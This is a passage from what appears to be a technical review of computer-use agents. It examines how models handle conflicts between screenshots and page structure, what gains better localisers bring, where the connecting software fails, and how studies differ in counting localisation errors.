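| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% | Not tested |
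| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% | 88% |

All five models could usually read the screen, but they often answered from the page structure instead. Two people who saw both sources for 120 items followed the wrong structure only 3% of the time, so the task was clear. The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only 42 items on 11 sites.

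Models didn't follow page structure in every kind of conflict with the screen. When a hidden label on a live page merely described a control in different words from the visible text, models followed the label at most 8% of the time. Five of the seven models tested also followed the screen for 80% to 98% of the mobile widgets. OS-Atlas was an exception, probably because it was trained to act on lists of elements.

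Reviewers confirmed that 114 of the listed mobile elements were stale and absent from the screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 99% of them as visible, InternVL3-8B 94% and OS-Atlas 75%. Qwen3-VL-30B classified only 19% as visible, although it was among the models most easily misled about text.

A further experiment suggests that models copy the text value directly. When the team blanked out the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input that spelled the wrong value, 63% of its wrong answers changed to what the screen showed. Blanking out the same amount of other text from the page structure changed 3% of them.

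Zhang and colleagues always count the screen as correct, which suits these items because the structure was either edited or older than the screenshot. If the screenshot were older, an agent would do better to follow the structure. Accurate structure also helped when the team blurred the target in the image. Two models answered correctly 54% and 59% of the time without it, and 95% and 100% with it.

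### Agents that receive both

When an agent gets both screen pixels and page structure, the form of its answer largely determines which one it follows. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only how it named its target. In conflicts, it followed the wrong structure 11% of the time when it wrote coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's identifier, 90% when it gave a number from a list and 98% when it gave a text label. But coordinates also produced the most errors when the two sources agreed, at 43%. When writing coordinates, the model still acted on 84% of the elements that existed only in the structure.

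One such click can ruin a longer task. The team gave three models short web tasks in which the page structure was wrong only at the first step. In tasks that needed at least two steps, the models recovered from a misled first click at most 3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared three precautions on four models that chose elements from a list. The table shows the results when the page structure contained the wrong text. A refusal counts as a failed action.

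| Precaution | Clicked the element named in the wrong structure | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Prompt to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Check an image of the chosen element and refuse if it doesn't match | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Same check, then search the screen for the right element | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The prompt cut GPT-5.4's gap from 51% to 5% when the model only had to report what the screen showed. It failed for clicks, presumably because an agent that has to answer with a list number still needs the list to find that number. The last method did best but needed about two extra model calls per action, and 3.3 to 5.5 on crowded Android screens. The extra calls also give the page more time to change before the click.

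Tactile may have the same problem, since it consults the accessibility tree first. Liu and colleagues list stronger cross-checks between the tree, the recognised text and the image as future work. Until then, a developer could choose an element from the page structure and confirm it with a small image of that element, at least before a payment or deletion.

### What a better localiser did for whole tasks

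If page structure mainly spares an agent from aiming, its value depends on how many tasks fail because the agent aims badly. The clearest experiment on this is in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025), which introduced Jedi, a localiser trained on 4 million synthetic examples, and combined it with two OpenAI models as planners. The table gives their success on OSWorld.

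| Planner | Planner also localises | Jedi-7B localises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

With o3, the better localiser added 28 points, or about 100 more completed tasks, which removed 36% of o3's failures. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 while keeping Jedi added 24 points, so the planner mattered almost as much. Jedi greatly improved o3's results even though it hit only 54.1% of the targets in OSWorld-G.

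These gains came from replacing very poor localisers. General models now locate elements much better, so the same change would probably add far less to an agent that already completes 86% of its tasks.

### Faults in the software around the model

Some clicks go wrong even when the model chooses the correct point. Shao and colleagues collected 335 failures caused by the software that connects a model to the screen, and traced 88 (26.3%) to the stage where this software observes the screen. In these cases, the model received wrong or incomplete information, or the software mishandled the target's location.

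UI-TARS-desktop, an agent program, was asked to send a WhatsApp message. It shrank its own window to a small transparent status panel and typed the message. The model then chose the position of the send button, which was visible through the panel. The software hadn't checked which window would receive the click, so the operating system delivered the click to the panel and the message wasn't sent.

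Clevrr-Computer, another program, always gave the model a screen size of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. If the real screen measured 2,560 × 1,440 and the model scaled its answer to the size it was given, it would locate a button in the centre of the screen at (960, 540) instead of (1280, 720). The click would land 320 pixels too far left and 180 pixels too high, and a better localiser wouldn't correct the error.

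Going by the paper's averages, about 39 of the 88 failures involved matching a target to a position or element. In one of these, the software rejected a button because something covered its centre, although other parts were still clickable. About 35 more involved references to things that weren't there, such as a request to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements. The remaining 14 or so, which include the WhatsApp and screen-size cases, involved information that the software didn't pass on.

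The 26.3% is a share of software faults, not of failed tasks. The team confirmed 99 faults from user reports and then looked for the same mistakes in the other programs, which favours faults that recur. The team also left out ordinary model errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often localisers miss.

### What other studies count as a localisation error

Estimates of localisation's share of whole-task failures range from about 3% to 90%, largely because the studies count different things. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assigns each failure a single root cause. *GUITAR* (2026) groups failures by where they occur in a map of an application's screens. *MatToolBench* (2026) examines runs in materials science software, and *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out which item on a website a user means. The table lists them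 alongside two studies of agent failures from earlier sections.

| Study | What its nearest category covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Misplaced taps and malformed actions | 3.2% of failures |
| *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* | Choosing the wrong element or misplacing the click | 11.9% of failures |
| *GUITAR* | Failing to turn an instruction with several conditions into steps | 18.2% of failures |
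| Choi and colleagues | Missing a target that the agent's reasoning had correctly identified | 27.5% of OSWorld tasks, 70.0% of WebForge tasks |
| *MatToolBench* | Landing on the wrong control after a valid decision | About 30% of inspected runs |
| *EgoUseBench* | Failing to match the user's description to an item on the website | 90.2% of failures in ordinary computer use |

*GUITAR* and *EgoUseBench* both use "grounding" in their categories. The term means localisation elsewhere, but neither paper's categories measure where a click lands. If an agent picked the wrong item and clicked its exact centre, that error would count towards the 90.2%.

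Papers can also classify the same mistake differently. Suppose an agent means to click Save but hits Cancel beside it. Choi and colleagues would call this a grounding error. *OSReward* (2026) would class it as an action error, or as a perception error if the agent had misread the label. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) separates imprecise clicks from work on the wrong file or cell range. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) has no category for misplaced clicks and divides 80 failed screen-based runs into trouble finding controls (38.7%) and trouble carrying out the workflow (61.3%).

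The figures also differ in whether the error caused the failure. Choi and colleagues allow several labels per task, and their four OSWorld labels add up to about 250%, so a typical task had two or three kinds of fault. A perfect localiser would not remove the other faults. In *MatToolBench*, the agent corrected itself in half of the runs with a localisation error, so these errors derailed only about 15% of all runs. In one of the derailed runs, the agent repeatedly clicked similar toolbar icons, opened 19 data grids and failed the task.

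If 11.9% of failures come from localisation, an agent that fails 40 tasks in 100 would complete at most about 5 more with a perfect localiser. That is far below Jedi's 28 points, but the agents and tasks differ. The 11.9% may also be too low, because the study counts only one cause per failure, and a run with both a bad plan and a bad click may be recorded as a planning failure.

An average share can also hide where the misses occur. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* that a small set of complex, uncommon interactions causes a disproportionate share of task failures. Their test therefore includes clicking, dragging and drawing, in tables, text and canvases as well as on ordinary buttons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble in *Computer Agent Arena*, in tasks that members of the public set for agents. Some agents understood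 the request but scrolled badly, clicked on things that weren't controls, or added text to a field instead of replacing it.
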